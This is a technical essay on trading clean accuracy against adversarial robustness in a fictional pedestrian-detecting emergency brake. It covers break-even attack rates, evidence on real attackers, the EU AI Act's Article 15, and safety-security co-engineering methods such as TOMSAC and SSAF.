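Suppose a classifier with a reject option labels an original image correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. A second classifier, built from the first, can withstand changes of up to ε/2 without ever rejecting. When the first classifier rejects an altered image, the second searches within ε/2 of that image for one the first accepts, and uses its label. The search always succeeds because the original image is within ε/2 and the first classifier accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most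 ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must be correct.

The new classifier's clean accuracy is at least as high as before. The impossibility proof of Tsipras and colleagues therefore also limits classifiers with a reject option, once the attacker has twice the budget. (Tramèr's text says half the budget, but his theorem implies twice.)

The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into one that detects attacks up to ε. It rejects any image if the original classifier gives a different label to another image within ε/2. But the new classifier's clean accuracy falls to the original's robust accuracy. If that was 75%, the new classifier rejects or mislabels a quarter of clean images.

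Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published defences. For 12 of them, the claimed results would imply a far more robust classifier than anyone had built. One defence's results on CIFAR-10 implied at least 56% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget where the best known classifier had 10%. That defence also wrongly flagged up to 20% of ordinary images, which would be unacceptable in a braking system. Most of the 14 had never been tested against attacks designed to evade them, and later attacks broke several.

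The search in the proof takes far too much computation for practical use, so a good attack detector could exist without giving anyone a usable robust classifier. Tramèr thinks this gap is unlikely to make good detectors easy to build, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Results with proven guarantees support his view. The best certified classifier he found had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified system with a reject option had 37% at 8/255.

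The proof doesn't cover printed patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a distance in the sense the proof requires. Detecting patches could therefore be easier, and patches are the more relevant case for a public road.

Tramèr's definition also counts every rejected attack as a success for the defence, which is true for the brake only if it can respond safely. If it brakes at every rejection, an attacker can stop the car with any image that looks like an attack, but if it ignores rejected images, it misses the pedestrian. With a radar, the brake could normally rely on the camera and switch to the radar when an image is rejected. This would cause fewer false alarms than braking whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, but the brake would not check the radar during an attack that the program failed to recognise.

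## How likely must attacks be to justify the loss?

If a missed pedestrian does the same harm with or without an attack, the fictional brake's Model B prevents more misses than it adds only when attackers tamper with at least one in 26 pedestrian encounters. Research on real attackers suggests that such attacks are far rarer. But attackers may react to the maker's choice of model, and the maker may not be allowed to exceed the limit on ordinary misses in return for fewer misses under attack.

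### What a Pareto front can decide

In the 2025 taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences on a plot of accuracy against adversarial robustness. The Pareto front consists of the options on which neither can rise without the other falling. Every other option is a bad choice, because some alternative is better on one measure and no worse on the other. Suppose the brake's maker has two more fictional models to choose from:

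| Model | Missed in ordinary use | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% |
| B | 3% | 40% |
| C | 3.5% | 45% |
| D | 2% | 55% |

B does better than C in both columns, so the maker can drop C. The plot doesn't rank A, B and D, since switching from one to another improves one column and worsens the other. Vassilev and colleagues write that there is usually no mathematically best trade-off and that organisations have to set their own priorities for each use. They deliberately make no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable.

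Even dropping C requires precise measurements. If the maker tests each model on 1,000 different pedestrians, the half-point gap between B and C in ordinary use has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it could easily be chance. The maker would also have a reason to keep C if it caused fewer false alarms than B.

The taxonomy says that maximising accuracy and robustness together may not be possible. Vassilev (2025), in slides about the same work titled *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, calls it impossible. The taxonomy's cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the impossibility proofs depend on properties that a given component's data may not have.

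### The break-even attack rate

To choose between A and B, the maker needs to know how often attacks occur and how much harm each kind of miss does. Let $q$ be the share of pedestrian encounters in which an attacker has tampered with what the camera sees. Switching from A to B adds $\Delta n$ to the miss rate in ordinary encounters and takes $\Delta a$ off the miss rate in attacked ones. If an ordinary miss does harm $c_n$ on average and an attacked miss does harm $c_a$, the added and avoided harm are equal when

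$$(1-q)\,\Delta n\,c_n=q\,\Delta a\,c_a .$$

Solving for $q$ gives the break-even attack rate:

$$q^*=\frac{\Delta n\,c_n}{\Delta n\,c_n+\Delta a\,c_a}.$$

Above $q^*$ the robust model does less harm, and below it the ordinary model does. For the brake, $\Delta n$ is 2 percentage points and $\Delta a$ is 50, so with equal harms $q^*=2/52$, or 3.8%. An attacked miss could do more harm than an ordinary one, for example if the attacker picks a road where cars go fast:

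| Harm of an attacked miss, relative to an ordinary one | Break-even attack rate | One encounter in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 26 |
| 10 | 0.40% | 251 |
| 100 | 0.040% | 2,501 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040% | 25,001 |

Now suppose attackers tamper with one encounter in a million. In a million encounters, B misses about 20,000 more pedestrians in ordinary use and avoids half an attacked miss on average. An attacked miss would have to be about 40,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one to make B the better choice.

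The break-even calculation by Raff and colleagues is a special case of this formula. It assumes that attacks always fool the ordinary model and never add to the robust model's errors. With equal harms, the break-even rate is then the lost accuracy divided by the ordinary model's accuracy. For the brake, this gives 2/99, or 2.0%, which is about half the correct figure because B still misses 40% of attacked pedestrians.

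The formula leaves out false alarms, which also count against B. Suppose B brakes needlessly in 0.4% of empty scenes and A in 0.1%. If a car passes 100 empty scenes for every one with a pedestrian, and a false alarm does a hundredth as much harm as a miss, the break-even rate rises from 3.8% to 4.4%.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) describes a similar hypothetical choice between a self-driving car that crashes once in a million miles and a more robust one that crashes once in a hundred thousand. The robust car has nine more ordinary crashes per million miles, so to be safer overall it would have to prevent more than nine equally serious crashes caused by attacks over the same distance. Hoffman considers the less robust car a reasonable choice if few people have both the means and a motive to attack it.

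### What real attackers do

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real products that someone would want to attack with changes too small for a person to notice, but found no convincing case. Spammers build their images from scratch, and people who stream stolen boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers tolerate visible changes. An attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Strong wind can also knock signs down. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a sign classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

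Their argument is about the form of attacks, which affects the break-even rate through $\Delta a$. B's 50-point gain applies only to attacks within its perturbation budget. If only one attack in ten fits that budget and B is no better than A against the rest, $\Delta a$ falls to 5 points and the break-even rate rises from 3.8% to almost 29%.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no evidence of an incident involving adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, web pages that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages looked unlike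 anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, Apruzzese and colleagues found evasion tricks that were decades old. The paper's project page has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

The phishing data could miss the most skilful attackers. The experts would not have seen any page that the detector confidently accepted as harmless, and a successful gradient attack could produce such a page. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

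A 2021 contest gives some independent support. Participants tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam protection, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and which doesn't respond immediately. An attacker has to get past every layer and gets little feedback on which one blocked the attempt.

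More recent work has not overturned the finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection systems, still cites it and argues that real attackers have no access to these systems' gradients. That argument is weaker for cars, because anyone can buy one and take it apart.

Larger collections of attacks don't yield a frequency either. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, analysed 89 attack scenarios from the MITRE ATLAS database of attacks on AI, the AI Incident Database and research papers, and called them all real-world. Raff and colleagues use a stricter standard, requiring malicious intent and a victim outside academia. They found that published "real-world" cases often fail it because researchers carried out the attack or reported the weakness to the company. Of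 the eight cases they examined in detail, only the Chinese tax fraud involved criminals who are known to have made money. None of these collections records how many inputs the systems handled without an attack, so they can't be used to calculate the share of inputs that were attacks.

Published success rates may also overstate what attackers with limited access can achieve. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, recent studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but common mistakes in those studies exaggerate how well the attacks work on commercial cloud services. If attackers on the road could make A miss only 30% of pedestrians and B 10%, $\Delta a$ would be 20 points and the break-even rate 9.1%.

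All this evidence makes a rate of 3.8% very unlikely for the brake, but it is much less useful for judging whether the rate is closer to one in ten thousand or one in ten million. An attack on a car could also go unrecorded, because investigators may mistake it for an ordinary miss.

### Attackers who react to the choice

Unlike fog, attacks might become more common when a detector handles them badly, but the formula treats $q$ as a fixed property of the road. Hoffman warns that persistent attackers will exploit whichever compromise a defender makes. If the maker installs A, small changes to the image become more attractive to them, while installing B gives them more reason to use large printed patterns or exploit scenes with low contrast.

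Deterrence counts in B's favour, but its effect has a limit. In the best case, nobody attacks cars with B at all. B then misses 3% of all pedestrians, and A does worse only if

$$(1-q)\times 1\%+q\times 90\%>3\%,$$

which means that $q$ must exceed 2.2%. Even perfect deterrence therefore lowers the break-even rate only from 3.8% to 2.2% with equal harms. The relevant $q$ is the attack rate that would follow if the maker chose A and attackers found out.

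Game theory can estimate this reaction by modelling the attacker's choices as well as the defender's. An attack is worthwhile if its chance of success times the attacker's gain exceeds its cost. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker moves first, since the defender can then train a new model on examples of the attack. A car maker usually has to move first, because the same detector stays on the road, where anyone can study it. Software updates turn the game into a series of rounds, but people may be harmed before each update.

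A car maker seldom knows what an attacker wants, although standard game models often require each side to know the other's goals. David Rios Insua and colleagues developed adversarial risk analysis, which uses probabilities instead. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) introduces the method, and *Adversarial classification* (2018) and *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) apply it to classifiers. The maker first describes an attacker's options, gains and costs, with a range of plausible values for each. A program then draws thousands of simulated attackers from these ranges and calculates what each would do against A and against B. This gives an attack rate for each model, and the maker chooses the model with the lower expected harm.

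For example, suppose a potential attacker is present at one encounter in 10,000, and the cost of an attack is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to five times the gain. Attacking A is worthwhile for the 18% of these attackers whose cost is below 0.9 times the gain, and attacking B is worthwhile for the 8% whose cost is below 0.4 times the gain.

| Per million encounters | A | B |
|---|---|---|
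| Potential attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks | 18 | 8 |
| Attacked pedestrians missed | 16.2 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary pedestrians missed | about 10,000 | about 30,000 |

B avoids 13 attacked misses. It would have avoided only 9 with a fixed rate of 18 attacks, so the reaction strengthens the case for B somewhat. But B also adds 20,000 ordinary misses, so an attacked miss would have to be about 1,500 times as harmful as an ordinary one to justify choosing B.

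These figures are no more reliable than the guesses about attackers behind them. The maker has replaced one unknown number, the attack rate, with several others, although evidence on attackers' costs and motives may be easier to find. The example also assumes that deterred attackers give up. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker takes the easiest route to the goal, so some deterred attackers would probably cover the camera or damage the car instead, which would make B's real advantage smaller.

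### One attack on a whole fleet

Ordinary misses are spread over the year and over many roads, but every car with the same software has the same weaknesses. Someone who finds a pattern that hides pedestrians from the software can publish it, and it will work on a million cars at once. It may also work on other brands, since Hoffman notes that an input that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task.

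This alone does not change the break-even calculation. If a miss did the same harm with or without an attack, an attack that affected every encounter would have to last 14 days a year to reach the 3.8% break-even rate. If a miss under attack did ten times the harm of an ordinary miss, a day and a half would be enough.

A fleet-wide attack could be worse than the sum of its misses for two reasons. Emergency services that can cope with a thousand accidents over a year may be overwhelmed by the same number in one afternoon. The maker might also have to switch off the brake in every car until an update is ready, and the system would miss every pedestrian during that time. If A had to be off for more than about a week each year and B could stay on, B would miss fewer pedestrians overall, even without counting those missed during the attack. The time the maker needs to send out an update can therefore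 matter more than the number of attacks per year.

### Deciding with ranges

When the attack rate is uncertain, the maker can check whether the choice stays the same across all plausible values. Suppose security experts put $q$ between one in ten million and one in a thousand, and say an attacked miss is 1 to 10 times as harmful as an ordinary one. Test results put $\Delta n$ between 1 and 3 points and $\Delta a$ between 30 and 60. Under the values most favourable to B, the break-even rate is 0.17%, which is still above the highest plausible attack rate of 0.1%. A does less harm across all these ranges, so the maker doesn't need a more precise estimate.

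If an attacked miss could be 100 times as harmful, the lowest break-even rate drops to 0.017% and the ranges overlap. The maker could then try to narrow whichever range affects the result most. If that fails, the maker could minimise the largest possible regret, which is the extra harm from choosing the worse model. Because expected harm is linear in $q$, this rule favours B whenever the midpoint of the range for $q$ is above $q^*$. With equal harms, it therefore favours B for a range of 0% to 10% but A for a range of 0% to 1%. The result depends almost entirely on the upper end of the range, which is usually the least certain number.

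Random audits can lower that upper end. If experts examine $n$ randomly chosen encounters and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that the attack rate was below about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate of 0.4% takes about 750 encounters, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. If the experts would recognise only one attack in ten, they need to examine ten times as many encounters. An audit also covers only past encounters, and attackers may become interested once more cars carry the system.

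Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, engineers rate how feasible an attack is, from very low to high, instead of estimating how often it will happen. They can base the rating on the time, expertise, knowledge of the component, access and equipment the attack requires. They then combine feasibility with the severity of the damage to get a risk value from 1 to 5. For the brake, altering pixels between the camera and the detector would probably get a low rating, because the attacker needs access to the car's electronics. A printed pattern takes expertise to design, but its rating should rise once someone posts a working file online.

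Such ratings help the maker decide which attacks to deal with first, and a threat can get a high rating even if it has never occurred. But the break-even formula needs a number, not a rating such as "medium". An easy attack can still be very rare because hardly anyone has a reason to carry it out.

### Limits that are not open to exchange

The break-even rate shows which model does less harm on average, but neither model may be acceptable. B breaks the brake's safety limit at any attack rate, and A always breaks its security limit. A maker who treats both limits as fixed has to find the design with the least expected harm among those that satisfy

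$$n\le 2\%\quad\text{and}\quad a\le 50\%,$$

where $n$ and $a$ are the miss rates in ordinary use and under attack. None of the four models qualifies, so the maker has to look for a different design, such as running A and B together.

Fixed limits prevent the maker from justifying harm to one group by a benefit to another. The pedestrians B misses in ordinary traffic are mostly not the ones attackers would have targeted. With fixed limits, the maker also doesn't have to rely on a very uncertain attack rate to decide whether an ordinary miss rate of 3% is tolerable. But limits can give odd results near the boundary. A model that misses 2.1% of pedestrians in ordinary use and 5% under attack would fail, while one that misses 2% and 50% would pass.

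Model A is a point below the safety limit, so the maker could switch to D, which is more robust and still meets the limit. But D misses 10,000 more pedestrians per million ordinary encounters. With one attack per million encounters, D would prevent, on average, about a third of a miss under attack. Extra misses do the same harm whether or not a design meets the limit, so the maker should still compare expected harm among the designs that pass.

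If attacks are that rare, the maker may have good reason to question the 50% limit. It should then propose a new limit, with evidence, to whoever approves the requirements, rather than quietly exceed the 2% limit to meet the 50% limit.

### When to review the choice

The maker should record the numbers behind the choice, so that others can see when one of them has changed:

| Event | What to estimate again |
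|---|---|
| Someone publishes a working attack on this detector or a competitor's | attack rate and attacked miss rates |
| Someone steals the model's parameters or training data | attacked miss rates, now with full knowledge |
| A new robust model loses less clean accuracy | added ordinary misses |
| The car gets another sensor | harm of each kind of miss |
| The brake is approved for new roads or many more cars | all of them |

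Theft of a model matters because it can let an attacker calculate an attack instead of guessing. Even one documented attack on a car should count for more than the likelihood ratings by Raff and colleagues, which rest on their own judgement.

Reviews should also follow a schedule, because some changes are gradual. A new detector takes time to train and test, so the maker must start work before the attack rate reaches the break-even rate. If attacks doubled every three months and a replacement took a year, the attack rate would rise sixteenfold before the replacement was ready. If a miss under attack were ten times as harmful as an ordinary miss, the maker would have to start when attackers tamper with about one encounter in 4,000, a sixteenth of the break-even rate.

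## What do law and engineering methods prescribe when requirements conflict?

Neither EU law nor the usual engineering methods specify how many extra ordinary misses the brake's maker may accept in return for fewer misses under attack. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and to resist attacks, but leaves providers to find and document a balance. Methods for developing safety and security together set out when the safety and security teams should meet and what they should compare. These methods work best for conflicts that engineers can foresee in a design, but a detector's loss of clean accuracy shows up only after training.

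### Accuracy, accidents and attacks in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the Act's main technical requirements. A high-risk AI system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle, and its instructions for use must state its accuracy. Article 15(4) covers accidents and requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. The provider may use backups for this. Article 15(5) covers attacks and requires the system to be "resilient" to outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

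*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares these terms with those of machine-learning research. In Article 15, robustness means coping with noise and distribution shift, while resistance to attack counts as cybersecurity. The brake's misses in fog would therefore fall under 15(4) and its misses during an attack under 15(5), while its ordinary miss rate is a matter of accuracy. The Act isn't consistent, however, because one of its explanatory recitals counts resistance to attack as technical robustness. An annex also calls for accuracy figures for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, so an overall average may not be enough.

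Nolte and colleagues read the wording on accidents as stricter than the wording on attacks, because only Article 15(4) contains "as possible". They suggest that a provider has more control over faults and unusual conditions than over attackers. Their reading is plausible, but it depends on two words, and Nolte and colleagues describe the standard for attacks as only slightly lower. Their reading also doesn't put clean accuracy first, because the Act asks only for an "appropriate" level of accuracy in ordinary use and applies its strictest wording to conditions such as fog.

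Article 9, on risk management, makes the requirement to be "as resilient as possible" more practical. Taken literally, that requirement would have no limit, because a maker could always add another sensor. As Nolte and colleagues explain, Article 9(4) calls for an appropriate balance between the measures that fulfil the Act's requirements, and Article 9(5) permits some remaining risk if it is acceptable. The right level also depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so the provider has to review it regularly. The technical documentation must record any trade-offs the provider makes. To justify Model B's 3% miss rate, a maker would have to explain why 3% is acceptable and why no better design was available, not just cite the duty to resist attacks.

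The Act regulates whole systems, but most researchers measure single models. A provider can therefore comply by combining two detectors or adding a radar, even if no single model is good enough. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider must assess each component and then combine the results. For the brake, that means testing the detectors together as well as separately.

The provider also chooses the metrics, and this choice can hide a conflict. Researchers often measure robustness as the difference in accuracy between unaltered and altered inputs. By that measure, a detector that misses 60% of pedestrians with or without an attack is perfectly robust. Nolte and colleagues want standards and official guidelines to explain how to choose a suitable measure.

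### The objection that the Act leaves trade-offs open

Carovano and Meinke (2021), in *Improving Fairness and Cybersecurity in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, object that accuracy, fairness and cybersecurity often conflict unavoidably and that the Act doesn't account for this. They were criticizing a draft, but Nolte and colleagues similarly conclude that the final text acknowledges trade-offs without explaining how to balance them. Nolte and colleagues don't expect the technical standards to prescribe a particular balance either.

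Carovano and Meinke propose a legal duty to sell only models on the Pareto front. This goes further than NIST's advice to compare defences on a Pareto plot. An EU body would choose the attacks to test against and could set binding thresholds. Where it set none, developers would have to pick a reasonable model on the front and explain why they had rejected the others. To illustrate this, Carovano and Meinke trained models that score job applicants from photographs of their faces, and plotted each model's error against its unfairness or its vulnerability to adversarial examples.

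The duty to explain rejected models would be useful because a regulator could see whether the developer had looked for alternatives. The Pareto duty is easier to evade. Developers can plot only the models they know about, so a developer who trains a single poor model could claim that it lies on the front. Models A and B would both satisfy the Pareto duty, although each exceeds one of the brake's limits.

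### When the rules apply, and whether they cover cars

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

The amendment cites the lack of standards as one reason for the delay. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that the system meets the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard yet for measuring accuracy or resistance to attack.

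According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat lane assistance in cars as a safety component because its failure could endanger people. The same reasoning would make an emergency brake high-risk. But under Article 2(2) of the 2024 text, Articles 9 and 15 don't bind car makers directly. The EU must take these requirements into account when it updates its vehicle rules, so for the brake's maker they are mainly a guide to future law.

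Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024) explain in *TOMSAC* that car makers must meet UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity to get many types of vehicle approved in countries that apply it. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning vehicle electronics, and ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, also require safety and security teams to communicate.

### Four ways in which requirements interact

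Co-engineering means developing safety and security together, with planned points at which the teams compare their requirements. Many of its methods use four relations that Piètre-Cambacédès introduced in 2010:

| Relation | Meaning | Example from the brake |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | one requirement holds only if another does | the detector's test results count only if nobody can replace its software |
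| Mutual reinforcement | a measure for one helps the other | a radar helps in fog and when a printed pattern fools the camera |
| Antagonism | the requirements or measures conflict | adversarial training reduces misses under attack but adds ordinary ones |
| Independence | neither affects the other | protecting customers' addresses doesn't change what the detector finds |

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues add two relations between failures and attacks. A failure can enable an attack, as when a broken radar leaves the brake dependent on a camera that an attacker can fool. A failure can also block an attack, as when a broken radio link stops an attacker from sending commands.

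For a learned component, whether safety and security requirements reinforce each other or conflict can depend on the conditions. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, adversarial training made them reinforce each other on grainy images but conflict in fog, and only tests revealed which effect it had.

Most co-engineering methods don't say how to resolve conflicts between requirements. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Kavallieratos and colleagues, in which 49 of 68 methods (72%) did not address conflict resolution. They also cite a comparison of 14 methods by Kolb and colleagues (2021), which found no new metrics for the strength of an interaction and no large case studies.

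### The brake in TOMSAC

TOMSAC is a method for managing trade-offs between safety and cybersecurity, and its first version is for road vehicles. It sets seven synchronisation points at which the development, safety and security teams align their work, three during the concept phase and four during product development.

At the first point, the teams agree on roles, schedules and the regulations they will follow. For the brake, they should also agree on who may change the 2% and 50% limits.

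At the second point, they compare goals. They first check that the goals protect every important part of the system, then fill in matrices that show how the goals affect one another. In this one, O means that the security goal at the top helps the safety goal on the left, and X means that the two conflict:

| | Nobody can hide a pedestrian | Nobody can trigger needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Brake for pedestrians | O | X |
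| Don't brake without a reason | X | O |

The X marks reflect the choice of how much evidence should trigger the brake. Requiring little evidence makes it harder to hide pedestrians but easier to cause false alarms. The conflict between Models A and B lies in the top-left cell. A team that relied on the wording of the goals would overlook it, because both goals are about finding pedestrians and so the O there looks obvious.

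The third point deals with requirements and the measures that are meant to satisfy them. Each team first checks its own measures against its own requirements. The teams then exchange lists, and each marks where the other's measures could help or violate its requirements. A third mark, C, shows that a requirement cannot be met without a certain measure. For the brake, part of the result might be:

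| Requirement | Radar | Discarding unfamiliar detections | Adversarial training | Signed camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few ordinary misses | O | X | X | X if checking causes delay |
| Few misses under attack | O | X | O | O |
| Few false alarms | X | O | X | no effect |

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues suggest that teams replace an O with a figure for the measure's effectiveness if they have one. The brake's maker needs figures for the X marks too. Model A would stay within its limit with an extra half point of ordinary misses, but Model B's extra two points put it over its limit.

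If a conflict remains, the teams compare alternatives in a table from an earlier method, the Cyber Risk Assessment Framework. They might enter B alone, A and B together, and A with a radar. Only the two combinations meet both limits on misses, and they add different numbers of false alarms. TOMSAC requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but it doesn't determine which acceptable alternative is best. To choose one, the teams still need an estimate of harm, for example from the break-even formula.

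At the fourth point, the teams repeat the comparison for the detailed system design and decide which part of the system will carry out each measure. At the fifth, they list the safety and security requirements that each piece of hardware or software has to meet. This can reveal a shortage of computing power. For example, if the brake has to process ten images per second, it has 100 milliseconds for each. If A takes 40 milliseconds, B takes 55 and checking the camera's signature takes 10, running them in sequence on one processor takes 105 milliseconds, which is too long. At the sixth point, all three teams review the detailed design, and at the seventh, they agree on requirements for production, maintenance and disposal, such as who watches for newly published attacks.

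TOMSAC uses 26 matrices, which Sabaliauskaite and colleagues generate with a spreadsheet tool they built. They tried the method on a platoon, a group of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio, and found that encrypting messages conflicted with delivering them quickly. They propose stronger hardware and lighter encryption to resolve the conflict. They also suggest sending safety-critical messages immediately and reserving more thorough protection for the others. This last suggestion is questionable because an attacker who wants to cause a crash would target the safety-critical messages. The case study shows how to use the matrices, but it reports no measured delays or attack tests that would show whether the vehicles became safer.

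### Separate teams with planned exchanges

TOMSAC keeps the safety and security teams separate between meetings. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019), which proposes the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF), gives reasons for this separation. Safety and security engineers define risk differently and often work in different places. Security teams tend to be smaller, so they can't attend every safety meeting. Some joint analyses take days, and security patches can arrive faster than a team can repeat the analysis.

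SSAF therefore lets each team work with its own experts and methods, but sets points at which they must exchange information. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) adds that the teams make their trade-off decisions at these points. To know what to exchange, the teams must understand how a change on one side affects the other. For example, a security team that wants a larger perturbation budget for adversarial training should ask for new miss rates for each group and weather condition before the decision. The safety team should report any new check that discards detections, because an attacker might learn to trigger it.

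The framework also links the teams' documents. When the security team changes a vulnerability's description, the link shows which related hazards need an update. This would suit a learned detector well if the maker also linked each test result to a model version, because both teams could then see which results no longer counted after retraining. SSAF's links also support a joint assurance argument.

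Exchanging information also carries a risk. Johnson and Kelly note that safety certification requires a transparent argument, which could show an attacker where the system is weak. For example, the safety team needs a report that Model B often misses people in dark clothes at night, but an attacker could use it too. SSAF therefore includes steps for restricting who can see which information.

Johnson and Kelly present SSAF as a candidate solution and describe only its expected benefits. SSAF is more flexible than TOMSAC but gives an inexperienced team less detail about what to compare at each meeting. The brake's maker could use TOMSAC's matrices during meetings and SSAF's links between meetings.

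### Conflicts that teams can expect

A list of common conflicts can help teams fill in the matrices. Menon and Vidalis (2021), in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, provide one, arranged by stage of development and use. These are some of its entries, with examples from the brake:

| Stage | Usual safety practice | Usual security concern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | use different, redundant parts | each supplier adds possible weak points | adding a radar |
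| Design | keep timing predictable | random delays can protect encryption keys | signing images |
| Maintenance | test again after every change | install updates quickly | retraining after a new attack |
| After an incident | keep working in a reduced but safe state | isolate or switch off the system | disabling the brake in every car |
| Risk assessment | estimate failure rates from past data | attackers' motives change the likelihood | estimating the attack rate |

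Menon and Vidalis stress that an entry marks a place to look for a conflict, which a particular system may not have. They propose resolving conflicts through defence-in-depth, which means overlapping layers of protection. The teams follow one field's practice, then add a layer to cover the weakness this creates in the other. In the brake, a radar could cover Model A's weakness under attack or some of Model B's additional misses in ordinary conditions.

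This advice is sensible, but Menon and Vidalis's own list shows that an extra layer can create new conflicts, because every added part needs a supplier, updates and tests. They leave a case study to future work, so they do not measure how often the approach succeeds.

### A planned return after training

The list has no entry for a model that becomes less accurate when trained to resist attacks. Engineers can't detect this conflict as early as most of the others. Before they build anything, they can calculate roughly how long encryption will take, but they can't calculate a detector's miss rate from its specification. When the brake's teams agree on limits of 2% and 50% at TOMSAC's third point, they don't know whether any detector can meet both. None of the seven points depends on measured test results.

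Teams that use these methods should therefore schedule another meeting for when the first trained models have results, and treat the limits as provisional until then. The order of work might be:

1. Before training, the teams record the reason for each limit, the attacks they will test and who may approve a change.
2. The developers train an ordinary detector and several robust ones on the same road images, with different perturbation budgets.
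3. Both teams measure misses and false alarms by group, weather and attack, then replace the marks in the matrices with these results.
4. If no detector meets every limit, the teams look at combined designs, other sensors and a narrower operating domain.
5. If that also fails, they go back to the hazard analysis and the threat model and ask whether the limits were right.

Rough prototypes are enough for the first round, and they should be ready before the maker orders cameras and processors. Johnson and Kelly warn that conflicts cost more to fix when teams find them late. If the tests show that the brake needs a radar, the maker can still change the design.

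The return also tempts a team to relax whichever limit the model has failed. In SMIRK's safety case, for example, the results used a looser limit on repeated misses than the written requirement. A team may have good reasons for such a change, but they should concern the harm that the extra errors would cause. If the model can't meet the original limit, that is a reason to change the design or limit where the brake operates.

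Repeated testing can make a poor model look acceptable. Suppose the developers try ten detectors that each miss 2.5% of pedestrians, and test each on a separate set of 149 pedestrians. A single detector has a 2.3% chance of finding every pedestrian in its set, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 21%. The teams should therefore use one set of images to choose a detector and keep another for the final test.

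This return is compatible with the AI Act, which treats risk management as a continuous process, and the minutes from it could serve as the record of trade-offs that the Act requires. The teams need to repeat the return whenever they retrain the detector, because retraining can cause negative flips.

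## How should the combined argument be written?

A combined argument for the emergency brake should cover one version of the brake and show that it keeps its errors within limits, both in ordinary use and under attack. The easiest mistake is to take the two halves of the evidence from different models. The safety case could be based on Model A, which misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary use, and the security case on Model B, which misses 40% under attack. Both figures are correct and within the limits of 2% and 50%, but a car that runs only one of the models breaks one of the limits.

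### One version for all the evidence

The mistake is harder to spot when both figures come from the same model at different settings. Suppose the brake runs A and B together and responds if either reports a pedestrian. The maker can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence that B needs to report one, but the pair may then miss more pedestrians under attack:

| Confidence B needs | Missed in ordinary use | Missed under attack | False alarms |
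|---|---|---|---|
| Original | at most 1% | at most 40% | 0.4% to 0.5% |
| Raised | at most 1% | at most 48% | 0.15% to 0.25% |

A case that cites at most 40% missed under attack and at most 0.25% false alarms describes a brake that doesn't exist.

Installing a model in the car can also change it. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, developers build a sign detector with one software library but run it in the vehicle on a lighter one, which stores the model's weights less precisely. This can make the detector less accurate, so the developers rerun the verification tests on the vehicle's hardware. Attack tests need to be rerun there too, because rounding the weights shifts the decision boundary slightly, and B may misclassify an altered image in the car that it classified correctly on the developers' computer.

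Their method, AMLAS, helps prevent such mismatches. It attaches the trained model as context to a single claim, that the model satisfies its safety requirements, and puts the claims about performance and robustness underneath. In Goal Structuring Notation, a claim's context also applies to every claim below it, so the performance and robustness claims must be about the same model. AMLAS covers robustness only to natural conditions, so the brake's case needs another branch, under the same context, to cover attacks.

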